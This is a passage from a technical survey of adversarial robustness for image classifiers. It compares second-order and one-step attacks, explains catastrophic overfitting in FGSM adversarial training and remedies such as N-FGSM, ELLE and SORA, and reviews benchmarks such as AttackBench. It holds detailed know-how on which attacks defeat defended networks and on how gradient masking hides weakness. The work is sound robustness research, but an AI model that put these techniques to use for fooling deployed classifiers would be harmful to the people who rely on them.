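| 0.3 | 41.0% | 40.5% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 34.0% | 32.5% | 17.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.0 | 21.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Adding the ordinary Hessian changed the result by at most 1.5 points, or three images. Smoothing the gradient, which involves no second derivatives, helped much more. At a size of 0.4, it halved the share of unchanged predictions, and at 1.0 it reduced that share to zero. Torop and colleagues ran the same comparison on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, for 15 combinations of dataset and size in all. Using the ordinary gradient and Hessian together was less effective than using the smoothed gradient alone in 13 combinations, equally effective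 in one and more effective in one.

The smoothed Hessian improved on the smoothed gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations and tied in two. The largest gain was 3.5 points, or seven images. It did worse only on CIFAR-10 at a size of 1.0, where adding the Hessian term made the attack 4.5 points weaker. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network may be too complex over such a distance for a quadratic model to help.

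These gains are small even though the smoothed Hessian makes the model of the network much more accurate. Within a distance of 0.25 from a CIFAR-10 image, the smoothed gradient predicted the score of the chosen class with a mean squared error of 0.013. Adding the smoothed Hessian cut the error about thirteenfold, to 0.00098. But this error is an average over random points, and an attacker needs the model to be accurate in one extreme direction.

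The gradients used to compute the smoothed gradient can also be used for the smoothed Hessian, but each noise sample then requires a d × d table of products. Torop and colleagues also tuned the amount of noise for each attack size, using a separate set of images. All their attacks move the image only once, so the comparison does not show whether PGD would have been more successful with the same number of gradients.

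### Proving that no better perturbation exists

Curvature has given its clearest benefit in a different task, which is proving that an attack has found the best possible perturbation. The method of Singla and Feizi can do this when bounds on the network's curvature are tight enough, so they added a penalty on the bound during training. They tested fully connected MNIST networks with the smooth sigmoid activation and 1,024 neurons per hidden layer:

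| Layers | Curvature penalty | Clean accuracy | Strongest perturbation proved | Closest boundary point proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | No | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | No | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The last two columns give the share of images for which the proof worked. The first, which Singla and Feizi call "attack success", counts the images for which the attack provably found the strongest perturbation of L2 length 0.5, whether or not that perturbation caused an error. With the penalty, this was every image, so a failed attack on such a network proves that the image is safe from that attack goal. A failed PGD run does not prove this.

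Finding the closest boundary point is harder, because the method can only use a limited range of penalty weights, and a looser curvature bound narrows that range. The bound multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices, so it loosens quickly with depth. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi also tried bounding the curvature only in a region around each image. This raised the average certified distance from 0.50 to 0.58 for networks trained without the curvature penalty. With the penalty and adversarial training, the distance rose only from 1.57 to 1.60, because the global bound was already tight.

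The proofs usually cover only one wrong class, the one with the second-highest score, so another class's boundary could be closer. They also do not extend to ReLU networks, because the scores of these networks have no bounded second derivative at the kinks. The penalty lowered the four-layer network's clean accuracy by three points, and Singla and Feizi leave scaling the method to larger networks for future work.

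## When one step fails: networks trained against one-step attacks

Adversarial training computes new perturbations for every training image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), because each update changes the weights and earlier perturbations no longer fit them. This makes FGSM attractive, since it takes little computation. Training against FGSM often goes well for several epochs and then fails abruptly, leaving a network that still withstands FGSM but that PGD fools on nearly every image.

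### What an attack costs during training

Ordinary training runs each image forward and backward through the network once per update. An attack with k gradient steps adds k forward and k backward passes. Training with FGSM therefore doubles the computation, and training with ten-step PGD multiplies it by eleven. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed more than twenty training methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 3.5 times as long as FGSM training.

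In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues tried to avoid the extra passes. A single backward pass can compute derivatives for both the weights and the pixels, so their "free" adversarial training repeats each batch several times in a row and updates the weights and the perturbation together each time. The saving is smaller than the name suggests, because with the recommended eight repeats and ten epochs, each image still goes through 80 forward-backward pairs, compared with 60 for 30 epochs of FGSM training.

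### How the loss bends

FGSM training lowers the loss at one point per image, the end of the FGSM step. Nothing in it lowers the loss between that point and the original image. Suppose that s is the fraction of the budget by which the image has moved in the FGSM direction, and that training has produced the loss

L(s) = 0.2 + 10s(1 − s).

At the original image the loss is 0.2 and its slope is 10, so a linear approximation gives a loss of 10.2 at the end of the step. The actual loss there is 0.2, and the network classifies the image correctly. Halfway through the step, the loss is 2.7. With ten classes, any loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) guarantees an error. A PGD attacker who moves a quarter of the budget at a time reaches this halfway point in two steps.

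FGSM now fails on the network in this example even though the adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. More FGSM training doesn't fix it, because the training images still come from the end of the step, where the loss is already low.

Researchers had seen signs of this problem long before they had this explanation. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported that networks trained on one-step attacks could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which they called label leaking. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct class, so the signs of the gradient contain information about that class that a network can learn to use. Kurakin et al. recommended computing the training attack without the true label. They also found that training with a single ε made networks robust only to that ε, so they drew a random ε for each training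 image.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks trained against one-step attacks were masking their gradients. Perturbations computed on a different network fooled them more often than FGSM perturbations computed from their own gradients, which should not happen if the white-box gradient is reliable. The researchers' one-step attack for these networks first randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by a fixed amount α, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from the new point. The random step moves away from the original image, where the gradient is most misleading, and requires no additional gradient computation.

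### Catastrophic overfitting

The sudden version of this failure became known as catastrophic overfitting after Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in 2020. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measured it on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at several budgets, averaged over three runs. The last three columns are for remedies explained below.

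| Budget | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.72% | 71.47% | 73.14% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At small budgets, plain FGSM training works as well as the remedies, or nearly as well. At 8/255 it leaves the network with no robustness, although the network classifies 84.89% of clean images correctly, more than any of the other three. Clean accuracy therefore does not reveal the failure, and FGSM accuracy can make a network look robust when it is not. Teymourian and colleagues tested an FGSM-trained network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It classified 36.61% of clean images correctly, 88.21% of FGSM images and 0.01% of PGD images.

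Whether a given run collapses is partly luck. Mehouachi and Jabari report 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack for random-start FGSM training at 8/255, but 0.00% under 50-step PGD for the same method, architecture and budget. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so the two figures can hardly come from the same network. Teymourian and colleagues report a mean of 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points for random-start FGSM on a ResNet-18. Three runs would give these figures if one kept about 42% and the other two fell to zero, in which case no run was close to the mean.

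### Overfitting to one step length

Teymourian and colleagues looked at what a collapsed network does at budgets other than the one used in training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and then attacked them at shorter and longer distances:

| Attack budget, in pixel levels | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained, under FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
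| FGSM-trained, under PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| PGD-trained, under FGSM | 70.87% | 64.14% | 50.86% | 40.66% | 31.47% |
| PGD-trained, under PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |

The PGD-trained network loses accuracy steadily as the budget grows. For the FGSM-trained network, a step of three levels lowers accuracy far more than a step of five, as in the example where the loss rises and then falls. At five levels the network is more accurate than on clean images, where FGSM-trained networks averaged 83.80%. Its accuracy is just as irregular in the direction opposite to the FGSM step, staying high at two levels and dropping sharply at six.

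They call this "epsilon overfitting" and describe it as previously overlooked, though Kurakin and colleagues had already seen that training at one ε protects against attacks at that ε. Their new detail is that training with a larger ε moves the peak in FGSM accuracy to longer steps, and training with a smaller one makes the peak sharper. Plots of the loss for collapsed networks on three quite different datasets show a bump close to the original image and a flat region beyond it. Networks trained in the ordinary way also have an uneven loss, but without this common shape.

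Once the bump exists, FGSM may produce training images with a lower loss than the originals. Lin and colleagues studied these "abnormal" adversarial examples in 2023 and added a penalty that grows with their number. However, Teymourian and colleagues found that the abnormal examples' share of the batch rose only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged, which suggests that they are a late symptom.

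### Random starts and larger noise

Wong, Rice and Kolter's own remedy was random-start FGSM, which adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, takes a sign step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to ε. If the noise and the gradient's signs are independent, 62.5% of the pixel values end up at the limit, and the average change is 86% of ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in 2020 that the method works mainly because of this shrinkage, since longer perturbations make collapse more likely. The failures at 12/255 and 16/255 fit this account, because slightly shorter perturbations would prevent collapse only up to a slightly larger ε.

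The account does not fit N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022. N-FGSM doubles the noise to between −2ε and 2ε, takes a step of ε and skips the clipping. Each pixel value therefore moves by between −ε and 3ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Half of these changes exceed the nominal budget of ε, and a quarter go against the gradient's sign. The perturbations are longer than FGSM's, yet in the results of Mehouachi and Jabari, training with N-FGSM gives 22.50% robust accuracy at 16/255, where training with random-start FGSM gives none.

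Teymourian and colleagues attribute N-FGSM's success to its step ending somewhere different each time, so the network can't learn to have a low loss only at the endpoint. This is plausible, but N-FGSM's settings do not carry over well to other data. On PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the usual settings gave 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Halving the step size raised this to 37.08%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%.

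### Penalties on a bent loss

Instead of varying the attack, one can train the network to keep its loss straight, so that the FGSM step remains a good one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly shifted copy, x + η, and adds the penalty

λ · [1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. On a plane they are identical and the penalty is zero. If they are at right angles, it is λ, typically 0.2.

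GradAlign is slow because its penalty contains gradients, which have to be differentiated again with respect to the weights during training. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM training, approaching the time PGD training takes. CURE and SOAR are related methods that penalise curvature more directly.

ELLE, from Rocamora and colleagues (2024), tests for straightness using only values of the loss. It draws two random points x_a and x_b from the box around the image and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − t)x_a + t·x_b, with t between 0 and 1. On a plane the loss at x_c is the same mixture of the losses at the other two points, so ELLE penalises

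[L(x_c) − (1 − t)L(x_a) − t·L(x_b)]².

For example, if the two outer losses are 1 and 2, the loss midway should be 1.5. A measured loss of 1.9 gives a penalty of 0.16, which is then multiplied by a coefficient of 1,000 or more. The penalty doesn't require differentiating twice, but the network has to process the three additional points. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE took twice as long as their own method and used three times the memory.

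Such large coefficients can make training unstable. On a WideResNet, the same researchers saw the penalty reach about 10²⁰, which overflowed and ruined the run. Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs with ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The best coefficient also depends on the dataset. It was 1,000 on CIFAR-10 but several times higher on PathMNIST.

### Changing the norm of the training attack

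Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that networks collapsed when they trained with an L-infinity step but not with an L2 step. Their method chooses a norm between the two. For a norm of order p, the best step on a tangent plane is

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q − 1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

As p grows without limit, q approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0, and the formula becomes FGSM. With p = 2, it gives the L2 step. For a gradient of (3, −1) and a budget of 0.1, p = 4 gives (0.095, −0.066), which lies between the L2 step of (0.095, −0.032) and the FGSM step of (0.1, −0.1).

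To choose p, they measure how many pixel values carry the gradient, using a quantity from quantum physics called the participation ratio:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

PR₁ is 1 if the whole gradient sits in one pixel value and d if all d slopes are equally steep. The cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d), which is about 0.8 for a gradient with random Gaussian entries. If 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values carried almost the entire gradient, the cosine would be 0.1. The sign step would then move the other 3,041 values by the full ε although their slopes are close to zero, and whether moving them raised or lowered the loss would depend largely on curvature.

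ZeroGrad, proposed by Golgooni and colleagues in 2021, leaves the values with the smallest slopes unchanged. Mehouachi and Jabari instead lower p for each image until the cosine is high enough, which reduces the changes to those values without eliminating them. This calculation adds about 2% to FGSM training time.

In their experiments the participation ratio dropped sharply as networks collapsed, but the drop could be a cause or a consequence of the collapse. A lower p might help simply because, with ε fixed, it also shortens the perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 length of a step is at most 78% of the FGSM step's at p = 32 and at most 13% at p = 4. The results with a fixed p fit this explanation. Training was stable at p = 2 and p = 4 but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD, and from about p = 32 the networks collapsed. Plain FGSM training also did not collapse when ε was 2/255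 or 4/255.

The adaptive norm's lead over N-FGSM at 8/255 is also narrow, at 42.43% against 41.65%, with a standard deviation of about half a point for each method over three runs. Under Pan and Yao's protocol, N-FGSM leads with 47.77% against 46.77%. Mehouachi and Jabari reached up to 49.62% with the adaptive norm by adding a noisy start and a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the step. This took 1.42 times as long as FGSM training. As a control, they trained with the same two additions and an ordinary FGSM step. Two of the three runs reached 49.34%, and the third collapsed at epoch 37. In this setting, the adaptive norm made training more reliable, but nearly all of the improvement in robustness came from the additions.

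### SORA: curvature from a gradient already computed

Teymourian and colleagues keep the sign step and adjust its length. Their method, SORA, uses its estimate of the distance to the loss's peak to stop training images from going much beyond it. With p now standing for the sign vector sign(g), the estimate comes from the quadratic model

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp.

If the loss bends downwards along p, the peak is at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). In the same model the gradient after the step is g′ = g + αHp, and substituting gives

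α* = α / (1 − v), where v = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁.

In the example with L(s) = 0.2 + 10s(1 − s), the slope is 10 at the start and 5 after a quarter of the budget, so v, the ratio of the two slopes, is 0.5. The formula then correctly puts the peak at 0.25/0.5, or half the budget.

The backward pass that updates the weights also yields g′ if it continues for one more layer, down to the pixels. One SORA update therefore needs two forward and two backward passes, the same as FGSM training. By then, however, the attack on the current batch is over, so SORA applies the estimate to the next one:

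- Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image and compute the gradient g.
- Move each pixel value in the direction of its slope's sign, by a random amount between 0 and α*.
- Clip the result to the valid pixel range, though not to the budget, and use it to update the weights. Keep g′ from the backward pass.
- Compute v and blend it into a running average with a weight of 5%.
- Set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but to no more than 2ε. If v is 1 or more, the loss is not bending downwards, and α* is 2ε.

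Using one estimate for all images makes sense if collapse affects the whole network at once, as Wong and colleagues had observed. The fixed numerator of 0.02 departs further from the derivation, which requires the size of the step actually taken. The random steps average α*/2, so the formula is consistent only when α* is about 0.04, or ten pixel levels. With ε = 8/255, the step starts to shrink when v falls below 0.68.

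A ReLU network's loss never curves downwards between kinks, so SORA would always take the largest step if it used an exact Hessian. The method can work on such networks because its two gradients come from points several pixel levels apart, with many kinks in between.

### A warning before the collapse

The same two gradients also provide a warning signal. PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′. On a plane it is 1, and for a short step of size α in a direction u, Teymourian and colleagues prove that

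1 − PertAlign ≈ ½α² · ‖part of Hu at right angles to g‖² / ‖g‖².

PertAlign therefore measures how much the gradient turns, while v measures how much the slope along the step changes. If the loss bent only along the gradient, v would fall while PertAlign stayed at 1 until the step had passed the peak. The researchers note that PertAlign is highest when u points along H⁻¹g, and see this as a link to the best second-order step. The link is weak, because H⁻¹g is not the attacker's best direction and a step that leaves the gradient unchanged would score just as well.

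PertAlign works as an alarm. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall around batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. The warning therefore came about 50 batches early, or an eighth of a 391-batch epoch. GradAlign's cosine and ELLE's penalty began to change at about the same time, so PertAlign's advantage over them is that it needs no extra computation. Before the collapse, GradAlign's cosine, which compares gradients in random directions, was higher than PertAlign. The gap closed during the collapse, a sign that the loss had become strongly curved in almost every direction and not just along the attack.

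In 2020, Li and colleagues proposed training with FGSM and switching to PGD whenever PGD accuracy dropped, but measuring PGD accuracy took most of the time. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using PertAlign to trigger the switch instead. Because PertAlign needs no extra computation, this could make the method practical.

### How well SORA works

The clearest gains are on PathMNIST, at a budget of 8/255:

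| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 1.94% | 0.42% |
| GradAlign | 45.71% | 0.78% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 18.84% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 79.80% | 40.52% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 43.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.49% | 47.50% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.62% | 54.47% | 50.70% |

SORA beats N-FGSM by almost 34 points under AutoAttack with the same number of passes. ELLE comes within a point of SORA but needs more computation. Two-step PGD is five points more robust than SORA and needs only six passes per update instead of four, so on this dataset the plain multi-step attack is still worth the extra passes.

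The comparison also favours SORA in one respect. Teymourian and colleagues gave every other method the settings its authors recommended, mostly for CIFAR images, but chose two of SORA's settings on PathMNIST because CIFAR-10 was too easy to show differences between the options. Raising one of these settings, the numerator, from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 19.90%. They also searched for better settings for the other methods. GradAlign's accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST never exceeded 8.65%, while N-FGSM and ELLE improved but did worse on CIFAR-10 with the same settings.

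On CIFAR-10, the adaptive part of SORA hardly operates, because α* stays at its maximum of 2ε after the first few batches. The noise and the random step then move each pixel value by between −ε and 3ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, with an average of ε. N-FGSM has the same range and average but produces more extreme values. SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.83%, almost the same as N-FGSM's 43.95%, while ten-step PGD training reaches 46.15%.

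On PathMNIST the step length changes throughout training, and removing the estimate reduced accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step for each pixel value reduced it only to 45.35%. This small drop fits poorly with the theory of epsilon overfitting, which emphasizes variety, although the random start still provided some. Not overshooting the peak mattered more here than variety.

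Results elsewhere are mixed. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA kept 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and N-FGSM kept 15.52%, and SORA's clean accuracy was eight points higher. But on Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet, SORA kept 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 45.90% with the smaller PreActResNet-18, two points above SORA, but fell to 7.13% with a WideResNet. The claim that SORA matches or beats the best one-step methods everywhere is too strong, but SORA did avoid collapse in settings where most of the others failed.

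### Cost and robustness under one protocol

Papers on fast training use different architectures, schedules and amounts of data, so their numbers rarely compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented the methods and trained each for 100 epochs, three times, without additional data. They used a ResNet-18 for both CIFAR datasets. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, with training times on CIFAR-10 relative to FGSM:

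| Training method | Time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.0 | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| Random-start FGSM | 0.95 | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 0.97 | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 0.91 | 48.64% | 26.20% |
| LIET | 1.31 | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| NuAT | 1.47 | 50.10% | 14.41% |
| ELLE | 1.47 | 32.46% | 21.21% |
| GradAlign | 2.81 | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| PGD | 3.48 | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 3.52 | 50.49% | 26.90% |

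FGSM-RS-CS combines a random start with a constraint that makes training progress more smoothly. Pan, Yao and colleagues developed LIET to remove label information that leaks into the training attack, a problem Kurakin and colleagues had described nine years earlier.

Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% in Pan and Yao's tests and zero in those of Mehouachi and Jabari. The difference is probably because Pan and Yao save the version of each network that does best against ten-step PGD on a small validation set. If a run collapses, they test the version from before the collapse. The FGSM-trained network's clean accuracy of 69.17%, well below that of the other methods, also suggests that the saved version came from early in training. Early stopping thus preserves much of the robustness, but the network misses the remaining training.

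Several one-step methods beat plain PGD training in these results, some by more than five points, but the comparison is not quite fair because they used weight averaging and plain PGD did not. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, added 6.2 points to PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 1% to its training time. No one-step method beats PGD with averaging on either CIFAR dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET leads it by 0.11 points, less than the variation between PGD's runs. The case for one-step training is its speed, since FGSM-RS-CS comes within two points of the best result on CIFAR-10 in about a quarter of the time.

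A training method can do well on one dataset and poorly on another. NuAT has the best one-step result on CIFAR-10 but the worst result in the table on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy also varied by 14 points between runs. On Tiny ImageNet it kept 10.20% accuracy, compared with 18.79% for N-FGSM.

Testing with PGD alone can hide such failures, because a network can learn to mask its gradients from multi-step attacks as well as one-step attacks. SSAT, a method by Kim, Lee and Lee, tries several step lengths along the FGSM direction for each training image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. The N-FGSM network on PathMNIST kept 55.39% accuracy under FGSM, 18.84% under ten-step PGD and 1.90% under AutoAttack.

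## Attacks compared at an equal number of passes

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose the networks, settings and rival implementations for their own comparison. AttackBench instead compares attacks under one protocol, as Pan and Yao did for training methods. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gathered 102 implementations of about twenty attacks from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks and some on four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

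AttackBench enforces its cap of 2,000 passes without changing the attack's code. It wraps the network in a counter, and once an attack reaches the cap, the wrapper returns a correct classification and a gradient of zero for every input. The attack can keep running but makes no further progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

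The benchmark measures how close to the original image an attack can find a misclassified one, which suits minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to search for the smallest budget ε that works. For L-infinity, the search starts at one pixel level and doubles ε until the attack succeeds, or halves it until the attack fails. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that worked. If the attack needs five levels to fool the network on an image, the search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and so on. The search splits the 2,000 passes among ten values of ε, so PGD gets 99 gradient steps at each.

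### The optimality score

An attack's robust accuracy falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. Cinà and colleagues turn this whole curve into one number:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy and A is the area under the attack's curve between budgets of 0 and ε₀. A* is the same area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. The limit ε₀ is the budget at which this best attack fools the network on every image.

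The areas reduce to a simple sum. If an attack first succeeds on a correctly classified image at a distance d, that image adds ε₀ − d to the attack's total, or nothing if d exceeds ε₀. The score is the attack's total divided by the best attack's total. Suppose there are four images, with these distances in pixel levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
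| Best of all attacks | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 100% |
| Attack A | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 75% |
| Attack B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 33% |

The best attack reaches the last image at a distance of 8, so ε₀ is 8. The best attack's total is 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 12. Attack A's total is 5 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 9, which is 75% of the best attack's total. Attack B always needs twice the smallest possible perturbation, and its total is 4.

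The scores depend heavily on the hardest image. If we add a fifth image on which the best attack and attack A both need 40 levels and attack B needs 80, ε₀ becomes 40. Attack A then scores 95% and attack B scores 86%, although their results on the first four images are the same as before. A gap of a few points between two attacks can therefore hide a large difference in the perturbations they find on typical images.

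### Cost against score

The table gives scores for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, with averages over all five networks. The last two columns show results for an undefended network and one with a discontinuous activation function that masks its gradients. For the trust region attack, the average is calculated from the separate results for each network, using the stronger of two configurations.

| Attack | Passes per image | Average score | Undefended network | Masked gradients |
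|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 257 | 46.8% | 67.0% | 0.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,961 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 57.9% |
| FGSM | 60 | 62.9% | 56.2% | 51.8% |
| Trust region | 131 | 81.4% | 84.9% | 64.1% |
| Basic iterative FGSM | 1,988 | 94.6% | 98.4% | 83.5% |
| APGD | 1,530 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| Targeted APGD | 1,213 | 97.6% | 99.5% | 94.7% |

FGSM uses 60 passes here because it searches over ε. The 40 forward and 20 backward passes are consistent with trying twenty values of ε, each taking a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient and another forward pass to check the result, although the paper describes a search over ten values. The gradient at the original image doesn't depend on ε, so an attacker could compute it once and test all twenty values in 22 passes.

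The search also helps FGSM beat DeepFool on average, because it chooses a separate ε for each image, which the DeepFool paper did not do for FGSM. DeepFool still does better on the undefended network, but the network with masked gradients and another network, on which it scored 27.0%, lower its average.

Carlini–Wagner scores low partly because of the cap on passes. Most implementations take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the optimisation for several values of the weight c, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the attack drastically. The L2 version is less affected by the cap, and one implementation scored 96.0% on the undefended network.

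APGD uses fewer passes per test image than basic iterative FGSM because its original code skips images that the network already misclassifies. The code computes 990 gradients for each of the other images, which averages 755 per test image because the five networks have an average clean accuracy of about 76%. Skipping images also accounts for part of targeted APGD's low count.

Targeted APGD leads basic iterative FGSM by three points on average, mostly because of the network with masked gradients. On the other four networks, targeted APGD averages about 98.3% and basic iterative FGSM about 97.5%. Cinà and colleagues find that nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its size does not determine the length of the step, and that the top-ranked attacks all adapt their step size. Normalising the gradient seems to matter more, since basic iterative FGSM comes close to the top with a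 fixed step size.

The trust region attack of Yao and colleagues is the most effective for a small number of passes. On the undefended network it scored 84.9% with 24 passes per image, whereas FGSM scored 56.2% with 60. Targeted APGD averaged 97.6%, compared with 81.4% for the trust region attack, but used about nine times as many passes.

The score is also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, all of which rely on gradients. On a network with the same kind of discontinuous activation, targeted APGD left about a third of images correctly classified. Croce and Hein reduced accuracy on that network to 8.0%, on a 500-image sample, using the gradient-free Square Attack with ten restarts of 10,000 queries. Targeted APGD's 94.7% in the last column therefore means that it came close to the best gradient attack in the benchmark, which may be much weaker than the best possible attack.

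### The missing second-order attacks

Cinà and colleagues list 22 attacks, counting variants separately, but not FHSM, L2HESS, ASOD or the Hessian-free attack. The trust region attack is the only one on the list with a second-order version, and they almost certainly ran the gradient-only version. It made 14 backward passes per image on the undefended network, which leaves few for Hessian-vector products. AttackBench therefore provides no evidence about whether using curvature justifies the extra computation.

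A cap of 2,000 passes would severely limit the Hessian-free attack by Qian and colleagues. At the tolerance they recommend, one iteration takes about 132 passes on CIFAR-10, so the cap would allow 15 iterations. Split across ten values of ε, that is one and a half iterations at each, compared with 99 steps for PGD. The attack's narrow wins over AutoAttack came without such a cap. With exact Hessian-vector products on a ten-class ReLU network, an iteration might take only 20 passes, which would allow ten iterations at each ε. Nobody has tested that version under the benchmark.

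### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of software library can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 with L1 budgets, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and 25.6% in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default instead of running it once, so it uses up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small values of ε. Some versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two class scores and then subtract them, although computing the gradient of the difference gives the same result in one pass.

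Another large gap appeared on ImageNet with L-infinity budgets, where APGD scored 39.1% with its original code and 97.0% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original code maximised cross-entropy, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. They don't test whether this caused the gap, and other results suggest that it did not, at least on its own. On CIFAR-10, the original code scored 97.5% and AdvLib 96.2%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Croce and Hein found that APGD with cross-entropy left 31.0% of images correctly classified, and APGD with untargeted DLR left 32.0%. Basic iterative FGSM, which normally maximises cross-entropy, scored 98.0% on ImageNet in AttackBench. Some other difference in the code, or in how the code interacts with the search over ε, is a more likely cause.

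Another version of APGD, in the TorchAttacks library, failed when it processed images in batches. It made one forward pass, computed no gradients and fooled the undefended network on no new images. When it processed images one at a time, it scored 98.5% and performed as well as the other versions. By the benchmark's formula, an attack that finds nothing should score zero, but the published scores for the failed runs are between 56% and 66%. Low scores are therefore hard to interpret for any implementation that often fails to find an adversarial example, including the Carlini–Wagner one, which succeeded on only 86% of images even with an unlimited budget.

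Attacks that use the same number of passes can also differ in running time. On the undefended network, basic iterative FGSM took 692 seconds in Foolbox, and PGD took 261 seconds in AdvLib. AdvLib is the only library in the benchmark that accepts a different ε for each image in a batch, which probably explains much of its speed.

### Whether plain PGD beats APGD

Doldo and colleagues reached a different conclusion about APGD when they compared it with fixed-step PGD on seven defended RobustBench networks at 8/255. APGD had 500 iterations per image, including restarts, and PGD had up to 500 but stopped when it detected a cycle. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column is calculated from their totals.

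| Network | APGD | PGD | PGD steps per resistant image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carmon et al. | 69.35% | 62.02% | 345 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.38% | 59.61% | 35 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 56.48% | 45.02% | 495 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (TRADES) | 51.01% | 40.30% | 495 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 37 |
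| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 41 |

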